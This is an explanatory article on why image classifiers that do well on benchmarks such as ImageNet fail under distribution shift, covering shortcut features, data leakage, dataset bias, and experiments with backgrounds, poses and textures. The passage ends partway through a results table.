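# Why computer vision systems that do well on benchmarks fail in more complex settings

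## What a vision model learns and what changes when it is moved

Computer vision is the use of computers to get information from images, such as naming the object in a photograph, finding pedestrians in the view from a car, or spotting signs of disease on an X-ray. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from example images. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with known answers. A system can score very well on a benchmark and still make many more mistakes in a hospital, on a street or in a forest. Much of this drop occurs because the images there differ from those in the benchmark, and because the model relies on cues that went with the right answer only in its training images.

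### Training and testing a classifier

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, one set per pixel. It turns that grid into a score for each class on a fixed list, say "cow", "horse" and "sheep", and answers with the highest-scoring class. Training starts from pictures that people have labelled. The classifier scores a batch of them, a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the training procedure shifts each of the classifier's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. These steps are repeated many thousands of times. The usual method, "standard training" (empirical risk minimisation in the technical literature), aims for the lowest average error over the whole training set. Nothing in the procedure specifies which property of a picture should decide the answer, so the classifier can learn to use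 any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error.

A large network can memorise its training images, so developers keep some labelled images out of training and use them as a test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of splitting one collection at random, so that both parts follow the same distribution. Accuracy on this test set is called in-distribution accuracy. With 50,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 90% is good to within about 0.3 of a percentage point, but only for further images from the same source. To measure out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on images from elsewhere, someone has to collect and label a test set from there.

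### ImageNet

Much of the research on this subject relies on ImageNet, an image collection introduced in 2009. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. Its builders entered category names into image search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the named object. From 2010 a yearly contest used a subset of 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds in the later editions. Since 2012 that subset has had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (a held-out set with public labels) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep secret. Because the test labels are secret, most papers report accuracy on the validation images (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*).

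The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet classification contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is missing from the model's five best guesses. A trained person gets about 5%. The organisers then retired the contest, but researchers kept using the dataset. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts only the first guess, was still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition when Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found objects from several ImageNet classes in a third of the images.

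A high ImageNet score seems to depend partly on matching ImageNet's labelling conventions. In their comparison, EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 91.3% on the original labels, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, scored 72.5%. With the new labels, GPT-5.4 gained five points and EVA-02 gained almost nothing. Some of that gain comes from a more lenient rule that counts any valid label as correct, but the rule applied equally to both models.

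Vision systems also do tasks other than classification. An object detector must draw a box around every instance of every listed object, and researchers count both the objects it misses and the boxes it draws around nothing. A vision-language model takes a picture and text and can answer a question such as "how many cows are behind the fence?" These systems also fail in different ways. A classifier with a fixed list of labels always returns one of them, a detector can miss an object and output nothing for it, and a vision-language model can write a fluent sentence that does not match the picture.

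### Distribution shift

Write *x* for an image and *y* for its right label. P_train(*x*, *y*) describes how often each combination of image and label occurs in the training data, and P_use(*x*, *y*) how often it occurs where the model works. Distribution shift means that the two differ:

P_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_use(*x*, *y*)

*Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers after such a change, uses this definition. The definition is broad, so researchers divide shift into kinds. The joint probability can be factored as P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) or as P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*), and the main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

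Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(*x*), changes, but the correct label for any given image, P(*y* | *x*), does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons, where a cat should still be labeled a cat. A model that had learned the correct rule for every possible picture would lose no accuracy, but training fits the rule only to the kinds of pictures in the training set.

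Prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, changes the share of each class, P(*y*), while the look of each class stays the same. Suppose a model checks apples on a conveyor belt by camera and flags 90% of the bruised ones and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. If half of 1,000 apples are bruised, as in the training set, it flags 450 bruised apples and 50 sound ones, so nine flags in ten are right. In an orchard where one apple in a hundred is bruised, the same model flags 9 bruised apples and 99 sound ones out of 1,000, so only one flag in twelve is right.

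This kind of shift has a known correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

P_use(*y* | *x*) ∝ P_train(*y* | *x*) · P_use(*y*) / P_train(*y*)

If the model gave an apple a 90% chance of being bruised, the corrected chance in the new orchard is about 8%. The correction needs reliable probabilities from the model and a reasonable estimate of the new class shares, and in practice either can be missing. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) adds that decision thresholds tuned on the old shares may not suit the new ones, and that plain accuracy depends on the mix of classes.

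Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), which means that the correct label for the same image changes. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook". The words once distinguished bulkier portable computers from slimmer ones, but people now use them interchangeably, so a photograph that once had one correct label now has two. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a more serious example from medicine, a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

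In practice, moving a model to a new setting mixes these kinds of shift, and they need different remedies. A method that compensates for a new scanner will fail when the share of sick patients has changed, which is why *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes identifying the kind of shift before correcting for it. There is some shift even between ImageNet's training and validation sets. The organisers gathered the validation images up to three years after the training images, by nearly the same process, but Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set and only kayaks in the validation set. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires.

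### What makes an environment more complex

"A more complex environment" is shorthand for several changes that tend to arrive together. Camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, show most of them at once, and Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used them to study what happens when a model meets new places. The parts are these:

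- Viewpoint. An animal may pass so close that only part of its body is in the frame, or so far off that it covers a tiny patch of the picture.
- Background. A fixed camera records the same bushes and rocks in every frame, and a camera in the next valley records others.
- Clutter and occlusion. Branches hide parts of animals. Indoors, other objects compete for the label: one ImageNet picture labelled "computer mouse" shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes.
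- Lighting and weather. Night brings low contrast and motion blur, and rain or fog can wash out detail.
- Camera and processing. Some of the traps used infrared and others a white flash. For hospitals, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) lists scanner, resolution, contrast and protocol under the name "acquisition shift".
- Unfamiliar object types. These may be new varieties of a known class, or things outside the list altogether. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) set a test in a new region with species absent from the training data. A classifier with a fixed list of species has no correct answer to give for those.
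- Changed class shares. Every trap location had its own mix of species.

Objects are easier to recognise in benchmark photographs. Beery and colleagues note that people who take pictures tend to centre the subject, focus on it and light it well. In the ImageNet contest, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture on average.

It is harder to establish which of these changes hurts most, because they usually occur together. For *ImageNet-X* (2022), annotators compared ImageNet pictures with typical members of the same class and marked which of 16 factors differed, including pose, background, colour and partial occlusion. For each factor, the researchers divided the error rate on the affected pictures by the overall error rate. This ratio was highest for differences in texture, subcategory (an unusual breed, for example) and occlusion. These are correlations within ordinary ImageNet photographs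 and may not hold in fog or in a forest at night. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) instead provides separate test images for unusual shape, pose, texture, context, weather and partial occlusion, so that researchers can measure the effect of each one.

### A cow on a beach

Beery and colleagues ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For cows on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another picture of cows by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

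A person recognises a cow on a beach by its head, legs and body. These are core features, which are part of the object and help identify it in any setting. Grass is a shortcut feature (many papers say "spurious feature"), a cue that predicts the label in the training pictures but not in the new setting. Photographs of cows mostly contain grass because cows mostly stand on it, and networks readily learn such cues. A random test split cannot reveal the problem because the test pictures also contain grass, so a grass detector and a cow detector would get nearly the same score.

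Three photographs tagged by one service do not prove that grass was the cue. The service may have had trouble with the size or pose of the animals on the beach. To show that the background caused the failure, an experimenter has to change the background while keeping the cow the same.

### Missing information, misreading and inflated scores

A model can do worse in the field than on its benchmark for three different reasons, which people often confuse.

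Some images don't contain enough information to identify what they show. Kisel and colleagues had a wildlife expert recheck ImageNet's "mink" class, and the expert called 30% of the validation images ambiguous, some because the animal was too far away and others because its distinguishing marks were hidden. Biologists who label camera-trap pictures have the same problem, and they get around it by looking at a clearer frame from the same sequence. More training on single frames cannot supply the missing information, but a better camera or a second picture might.

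In other cases the image contains the necessary information but the model misreads it, as with the cow on the beach, which people recognize easily. A rough way to tell misreading from missing information is to show a competent person the same pixels. If the person succeeds, the information was there. A person's failure is weaker evidence that the information was missing, particularly in medicine, where a model may pick up patterns that experts overlook.

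Deliberate attacks also make models misread images, but they are a separate problem from changes such as fog or a new scanner, which happen without anyone trying to fool the model. To force a mistake, an attacker computes a change to the picture that is often too slight for a person to notice.

Finally, the model may never have been as good as its score. The usual cause is leakage, an overlap between training and test images that lets a model do well by remembering. Brain scans are prone to this because one patient's scan yields many similar slices. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, cites an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy was 94% when slices from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, and 66% when they could not. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*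 (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) describes the same problem in optical scans of the eye and of breast tissue, where neighbouring images share even their noise.

Test images also leak into training data in general-purpose image collections, though less often. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) searched seven popular datasets for test images that also occur in training data and found some in every one, up to about 10% counting near-identical copies. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a small and heavily used benchmark, and for 10% in the related CIFAR-100. Leakage usually raises the score, but it can also lower it. ImageNet has 797 validation images that also appear in the training set under a different label, so a model that has memorized the training labels gets them wrong. When Kisel and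 colleagues removed these images, the accuracy of one standard network rose by about one point.

A single study can show both an inflated test score and a real drop in accuracy on new data. For *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) took 4,160 photographs of 172 pieces of household and medical waste in northern Bangladesh. A random split put pictures of 155 of those items in both the training and test sets. For models trained from scratch, this leakage overstated accuracy on unseen items by 15 to 19 percentage points. On a split that kept all photographs of an item in the same set, the best of the models first trained on ImageNet had an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 98.8%. Yet the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained models fell by 15 to 22 points on a second set of waste photographs, from Dhaka. Leakage cannot explain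 that fall, because the second split put no item in both the training and test sets.

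## Up to 2017: early signs that models learn the dataset

### The tank story

For decades, machine learning teachers have used a story about tanks to warn students about shortcut features. In the usual version, researchers working for the US Army take 100 photographs of woods with camouflaged tanks and 100 of woods without. They train a neural network on half of the pictures, and it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tries the network on new photographs, where it does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that the tank pictures were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

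This probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to the early 1990s and found no original report behind any of them. The tellers disagree about nearly every detail. In a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks appear on the sunny day. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that the two rolls of film had been developed differently. Other versions blame the time of day, or have the network compare American tanks with Russian ones. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, searched separately and found a collection of tank images that seemed a possible source, but ruled it out because the story was already in print by 1992.

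In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall of Philco-Ford did build a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their 1964 paper mentions no failure, and a related study used a filter that removes overall brightness from the image. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier and suggested there that the network only told bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks that the talk concerned Kanal and Randall's work, and that people who retold Fredkin's suggestion turned it into a finding. This is plausible but remains a guess, because Fredkin did not name the speaker.

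Similar mistakes have certainly happened. Branwen quotes the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the answer, showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. In another popular example, a classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow, but Ribeiro and colleagues had trained it badly on purpose in 2016 to see whether people would notice.

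Branwen argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Developers now standardise brightness, vary their training pictures at random and usually start from a network already trained on a large collection. These steps would probably stop a network from sorting photographs by average brightness. They would do much less to stop it from relying on bubbles, which have edges and textures just as insects do.

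### Caltech-101

By the mid-2000s, researchers had begun to find such regularities in their own benchmarks. Caltech-101 was one of the most popular. Its public record, *Caltech 101* (Li, Andreetto and Ranzato, 2022), lists 101 object categories, most with about 50 images, which the three researchers gathered in September 2003.

Ponce, Berg and colleagues (2006), in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, complained that the objects were nearly all centred, in a standard pose and about the same size within each class, with little or nothing around them. They illustrated this with a test by Antonio Torralba, who resized all the pictures in a class to the same size and averaged them pixel by pixel. If the objects had varied in position and pose, the average would have been a roughly even blur, but in many classes a person could still recognise the object.

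Accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006. A baseline that only compared small greyscale pictures with one another scored 16%, barely below the 2004 method. Ponce and colleagues doubted that the later gains came from better models of objects. The three best methods represented images in completely different ways but scored almost the same, and researchers had been able to tune the methods' settings to this one dataset for years.

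The 2005 PASCAL contest, on recognising motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people, used two test sets. The organisers made the first by randomly splitting pictures from standard collections into training and test sets, and the second from new sources such as Google image search and local photographs. Systems performed worse on the second.

Backgrounds seem to explain part of the difference. The methods of the time used hand-designed formulas to describe many small patches of an image, then trained a classifier on those descriptions. Zhang and colleagues, whose study Ponce and colleagues summarise, separated the patches on the object from those around it. The surrounding patches alone were often enough to identify the category on the first test set, but they were nearly useless for bicycles on the second.

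Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a classifier used the background as a cue even when the object was visible. They trained one to find people in ordinary pictures, and its performance fell sharply on pictures whose background patches came from other images at random. A second classifier, trained on pictures with shuffled backgrounds, did about as well on ordinary pictures as the first, so it lost little by not using the background cue.

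### Torralba and Efros name the dataset

Five years later, Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, asked whether the problem extended to datasets in general. They took 1,000 training images from each of 12 well-known datasets and trained a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier could do little better than guess. Their best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

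Some of this is unsurprising, since street scenes differ from pictures of single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from the pictures in five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often partly blocked the cars in LabelMe, a collection of everyday scenes.

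They then measured how much these differences hurt performance. For each of six datasets, they trained a classifier to find pictures containing a car, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, and tested it on all six. The scores below are average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without. The maximum is 100, and a random ranking would get about 5. Rows give the training dataset and columns the test dataset.

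| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 |

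The average score was 53.4 when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they did not. When the task was to draw a box around each car, the average fell from 72.4 to 44.8. Results were similar when the task involved recognizing people instead of cars.

Comparing scores down a column of this table keeps the test pictures fixed. In five of the six columns, the classifier trained on that column's dataset scored highest, often by a wide margin. On Caltech-101 it scored 96.9, and the best of the others scored 52.3. Comparing scores along a row can mislead, because some datasets are harder than others. Branwen, for instance, cites the ImageNet car classifier, which fell from 57 on its own pictures to 36 on PASCAL's. But a classifier trained on PASCAL scored only 35 on those pictures, so the ImageNet classifier did no worse for having been trained on a different dataset.

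Torralba and Efros suggested four causes. Collectors choose certain kinds of pictures, photographers frame objects in habitual ways (in a Google search for mugs, nearly all the handles pointed right), and annotators use different words for the same thing. The fourth cause, which they thought had received the least attention, is the choice of pictures without the object. A classifier can learn to detect water instead of boats unless its training set also has many pictures of rivers and lakes without boats. To test this, they kept each dataset's cars but took the car-free examples from all six datasets. Scores for drawing boxes around cars fell by 16% to 20% on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, but not on ImageNet, whose own car-free pictures were more varied.

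They also estimated how much a training image was worth outside its own dataset. For finding cars in PASCAL, one LabelMe example was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL example. They summed up the value of existing datasets for training real-world systems as "better than nothing, but not by much".

These classifiers were much weaker than today's neural networks, which may explain some of the low scores. Torralba and Efros anticipated this objection and argued that no reasonable algorithm could recognise a family car from the side if its training data defined "car" as the rear view of a racing car.

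### The watermark and the leaves

A cross-dataset test can show that a classifier has lost accuracy without showing which cue it relied on. In a few cases, researchers later found the cue.

One early sign came from the PASCAL dataset, where Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) made heatmaps of the pixels that drove a classifier's decisions and found that it was recognising horses by a photographer's copyright watermark. As Branwen notes, this was an older type of classifier built on hand-designed features, and a neural network given the same task used parts of the horse. But the network may also have used a shortcut, since it seemed to recognise aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them. This is harder to judge than the watermark, which is clearly not part of a horse, because sky is real evidence for an aeroplane in most photographs and only misleads when the aeroplane is somewhere like a hangar.

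*Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé, 2016) trained neural networks to classify leaf photographs into 38 combinations of crop and disease (or no disease). The photographs came from PlantVillage, a public collection taken under controlled conditions. The best network scored over 99% on held-out images from the collection. On pictures from other sources, accuracy was about 31%, which is far above the 2.6% expected from guessing but too low to be of much use to farmers.

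Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering Bias in the PlantVillage Dataset*, later trained a model on only eight background pixels from each picture. With 38 classes to choose from, the model was right 49% of the time, so the background contained a good deal of information about the class. Pictures of the same class probably shared a backdrop and lighting, a problem much like Dietterich's bubbles. We don't know whether the 2016 networks used this information, and the pictures from elsewhere also differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the 68-point drop came from the background.

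### Modern networks and web-scale datasets

Dataset builders responded to the criticism by collecting far more pictures from far more places. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the naming game to see whether this had helped. Their main test used YFCC (100 million images from the photo site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (a billion images from a general web crawl). After training on a million images from each, a modern network correctly named the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

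The result also held for other combinations of datasets. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from a group of six, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the main test. Twenty people with a machine learning background, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

The networks were not just memorising. When Liu and He divided a single dataset at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart, it did no better than chance on new pictures. They also tested whether the networks were picking up technical traces unrelated to what a picture shows, such as those left by image compression. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% when they blurred the images, added noise or shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels, so they concluded that such traces were not the main explanation.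 *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) later tried to identify exactly how the datasets differ.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that Liu and He dismissed technical traces too quickly. The datasets' images differ in original size, and resizing them to the network's input size leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures with no objects or scenes, each 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the researchers retrained the networks on images first shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%. They also cite findings that vision networks retain traces of the camera model and of compression.

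To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the pictures into three groups with DINOv2, a network trained without labels and meant to ignore changes of size and colour. The groups matched the three datasets only 47% of the time, and they conclude that the datasets barely differ in content. The texture experiment is convincing evidence that networks use image size, but the grouping result is weaker evidence that the content is similar. Pictures may fall most naturally into groups such as people, products and landscapes, even if each dataset has them in different proportions. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features named the right dataset 67% of the time, though it may have used leftover technical traces.

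The high score in the naming game matters less to someone who wants to use a vision model than it first appears, because a network trained to tell datasets apart is rewarded for finding any difference between them. A network trained to recognise dogs benefits from using image size only if dog pictures tend to have a particular size. Such correlations can easily arise when the classes come from different sources, for example when one hospital supplies most of the X-rays of sick patients. Even without such a shortcut, a model can do badly on a new dataset because it has seen too few similar pictures.

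Liu and He tested transfer more directly by training a network on each of the six datasets and evaluating it on all six. The datasets don't share a set of labels, so the task was to match altered versions of the same picture. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss on held-out images. An equal mixture of all six, with no more images in total, gave the lowest average loss (1.87, against 1.91 for the best single dataset). These losses can't be converted into a number of misrecognised objects.

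## 2018 and 2019: experiments on background, texture and pose

By 2017 many people thought neural networks had caught up with humans at recognising objects. The best networks made fewer errors than a trained person in the ImageNet contest, and networks had matched experts on a few tasks in medicine and field biology. Beery and colleagues thought 2017 might be remembered as the year machines overtook people at sorting images into categories. They also suspected that the networks mostly matched memorised patterns, because accuracy seemed to drop whenever someone tried a network on a new dataset. Over the next few years, several groups tested this suspicion with controlled experiments. They took objects a network recognised well and changed one thing, such as the place, background, pose or surface texture.

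### Animals at new camera sites

A combination of several networks had reached 94.9% accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of more than three million camera-trap pictures from 225 sites in the African savanna. But Beery and colleagues found no earlier study that had tested a camera-trap classifier at sites that were not in its training data.

For their own test they took 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, labeled with 15 kinds of animal. Because all the cameras were in one region, the species and plants varied little between them. They picked nine cameras at random to supply only test pictures, and used a tenth camera to decide when to stop training. From the other ten, they used pictures taken on even-numbered days for training and those from odd-numbered days as a separate test set, which kept the seasons the same in both. When they split the pictures at a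 single date instead, changes in the vegetation and the mix of animals made the task harder even at cameras used in training.

The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard network first trained on ImageNet. The table gives the error rate of its top prediction for each image. The cameras take photos in short bursts, so the researchers also scored each burst by the network's most confident prediction.

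| Input to the classifier | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole picture, scored by burst | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped picture, scored by burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Moving to a new site roughly doubled the error in every case. More pictures from the old sites would not have helped much, since in a separate set of runs, using four times as many training pictures per site raised accuracy on cropped animals at new sites by less than three points. The overall mix of species was similar at old and new sites, so prevalence shift probably explains little of the gap.

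The background is an obvious possible cause of the gap between known and new sites, because the classifier could have learned the scenery at each known site. Cropping removed most of the scenery and cut the gap from 22 points to 11. But cropping also enlarges the animal, which helps at any site, and it doesn't remove differences in camera type, flash and viewing angle. The experiment therefore measures how much performance drops when the camera moves and the animals stay the same, but not how much of that drop comes from the background.

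Performance fell much less at new sites for finding animals than for identifying them. Two object detectors each had an average precision of about 77 at known sites and 71 at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident frame of each burst, both scored about 85 at known and new sites.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) kept the objects in ImageNet pictures and changed the backgrounds, which nobody had done with the cows on the beach. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. Software then cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another picture, whose original object had already been removed.

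Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which can cause errors even if the new background is harmless. The researchers therefore made one set of pictures with backgrounds from the same class (a dog on another dog's lawn) and one with backgrounds from a random class. A ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of those with a same-class background and 76.3% of those with a random one. Because both edited sets have rough edges, only the six-point difference between them fairly measures the effect of the wrong background. Across five networks trained on the full ImageNet, this difference was between 6 and 14 points. For networks trained only on the nine broad classes, it was 13 to 22 points, and the researchers could not fully explain why these networks did worse.

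In the same experiments, Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each cut-out object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made a network answer with the background's class. A randomly chosen background does far less harm. They also estimated that their networks needed the background to classify about 35% of ordinary pictures correctly. They counted a picture if the network recognised the original but failed on the same object with a random background, so the estimate includes some pictures that the cutting and pasting spoiled.

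The background contains a lot of information about the object. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Training a network on objects with random backgrounds raised its accuracy on such pictures by 17 points, but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs, where the background helps identify the object.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at guessing the object from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. So the rise in ImageNet scores did not come only from better use of shortcuts. Researchers still use cut-out objects as a control. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), for example, places them on black, white or random-noise backgrounds to measure how well a model recognises the object by itself.

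### Familiar objects in strange poses

A dog pasted onto a new background keeps its original pose. To vary the pose as well, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used three-dimensional models in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought about 100 models and kept the 30 best, each from an ImageNet class that might appear in traffic, such as school bus, fire truck or traffic light. They rendered each object against a plain background so that the background gave no clue to its class. Inception-v3 was right 83% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object, compared with 77% on ImageNet's own photographs, so the artificial look of the images was not much of a problem.

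Then they drew poses at random, with any rotation, any position in the frame and a wide range of distances. The network classified the median object correctly in 3.09% of poses. People often quote this result as "97% of poses fool the network", which is correct if "pose" includes position and distance, but the figure does not apply to rotation alone. The network's correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera, so some of the failures must have occurred because the object appeared small. A person could recognise the object in many of the misclassified pictures, though probably not all.

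In a second test, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses of each object that the network had classified correctly and changed one quantity at a time. Turning the object about its vertical axis caused a mistake in 69% of tries (the median across objects), tipping it forwards or backwards in 83%, and rolling it sideways in 81%. The smallest rotation that caused a mistake was typically only 8 to 10 degrees. However, the starting poses came from the random draw, so many may already have been close to poses the network would misclassify. Rotating a bus from a squarely frontal view would probably cause fewer mistakes.

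The researchers also varied the lighting, which changed accuracy by only about two points. This is weak evidence that lighting doesn't matter, since an accuracy of 3% leaves little room for a further drop.

Two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, also misclassified more than 99% of the images that Inception-v3 got wrong with the most confidence. An object detector trained on a different dataset got 75.5% of them wrong. One likely reason for these shared failures is that all the networks learned from photographs taken by people, who rarely photograph objects from angles such as the underside of a fire truck.

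Adding the missing poses to the training set only partly solved the problem. It cut AlexNet's error on random poses of the 30 objects from 99.7% to 6.7%, but error on seven new objects from the same classes fell only to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognize those particular objects from odd angles, but not buses or trucks in general. One object per class may be too few to learn that from. Rendered objects in random poses in empty space are also an extreme test. ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, varied pose and background in real photographs.

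### Shape and texture in conflict

Most image networks of the time were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The usual explanation of their success was that early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine parts into whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that networks identify objects mainly by texture, the repeated fine pattern of a surface such as fur or skin.

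They did this with pictures in which shape and texture conflict. They started from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, keeping only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks then sorted each picture into one of 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, and their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture.

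Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, still reached 70% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. If small patches are nearly enough, standard training does little to make a network learn overall shape. The researchers therefore repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these pictures the small-patch network reached only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of its cue-conflict answers, although its architecture was unchanged.

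A network trained only on the repainted pictures got 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right on its first guess, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both kinds of picture, followed by a final round on ImageNet alone, gave 76.7%. Networks trained on repainted pictures were also more accurate on images with noise, changed contrast and most other distortions the researchers tried, though not blur.

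Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the network's reliance on shape, which noise and bad weather damage less than they damage texture. Mummadi and colleagues weakened this explanation in 2021, when they reported that training on repainted pictures may make a network more robust whether or not it comes to prefer shape. The variety of styles may matter more than the loss of texture.

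### The 2025 challenge to the texture claim

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict test. First, the borrowed texture brought colours and bits of outline with it. Second, it covered the background as well as the object, so a network had more of it to pick up. Third, participants answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

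They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured the remaining accuracy. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into square tiles and shuffling them. Nine large tiles break up the overall outline, and 36 small ones also break up parts such as ears and wheels. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from an alphabetical list of names. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

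| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
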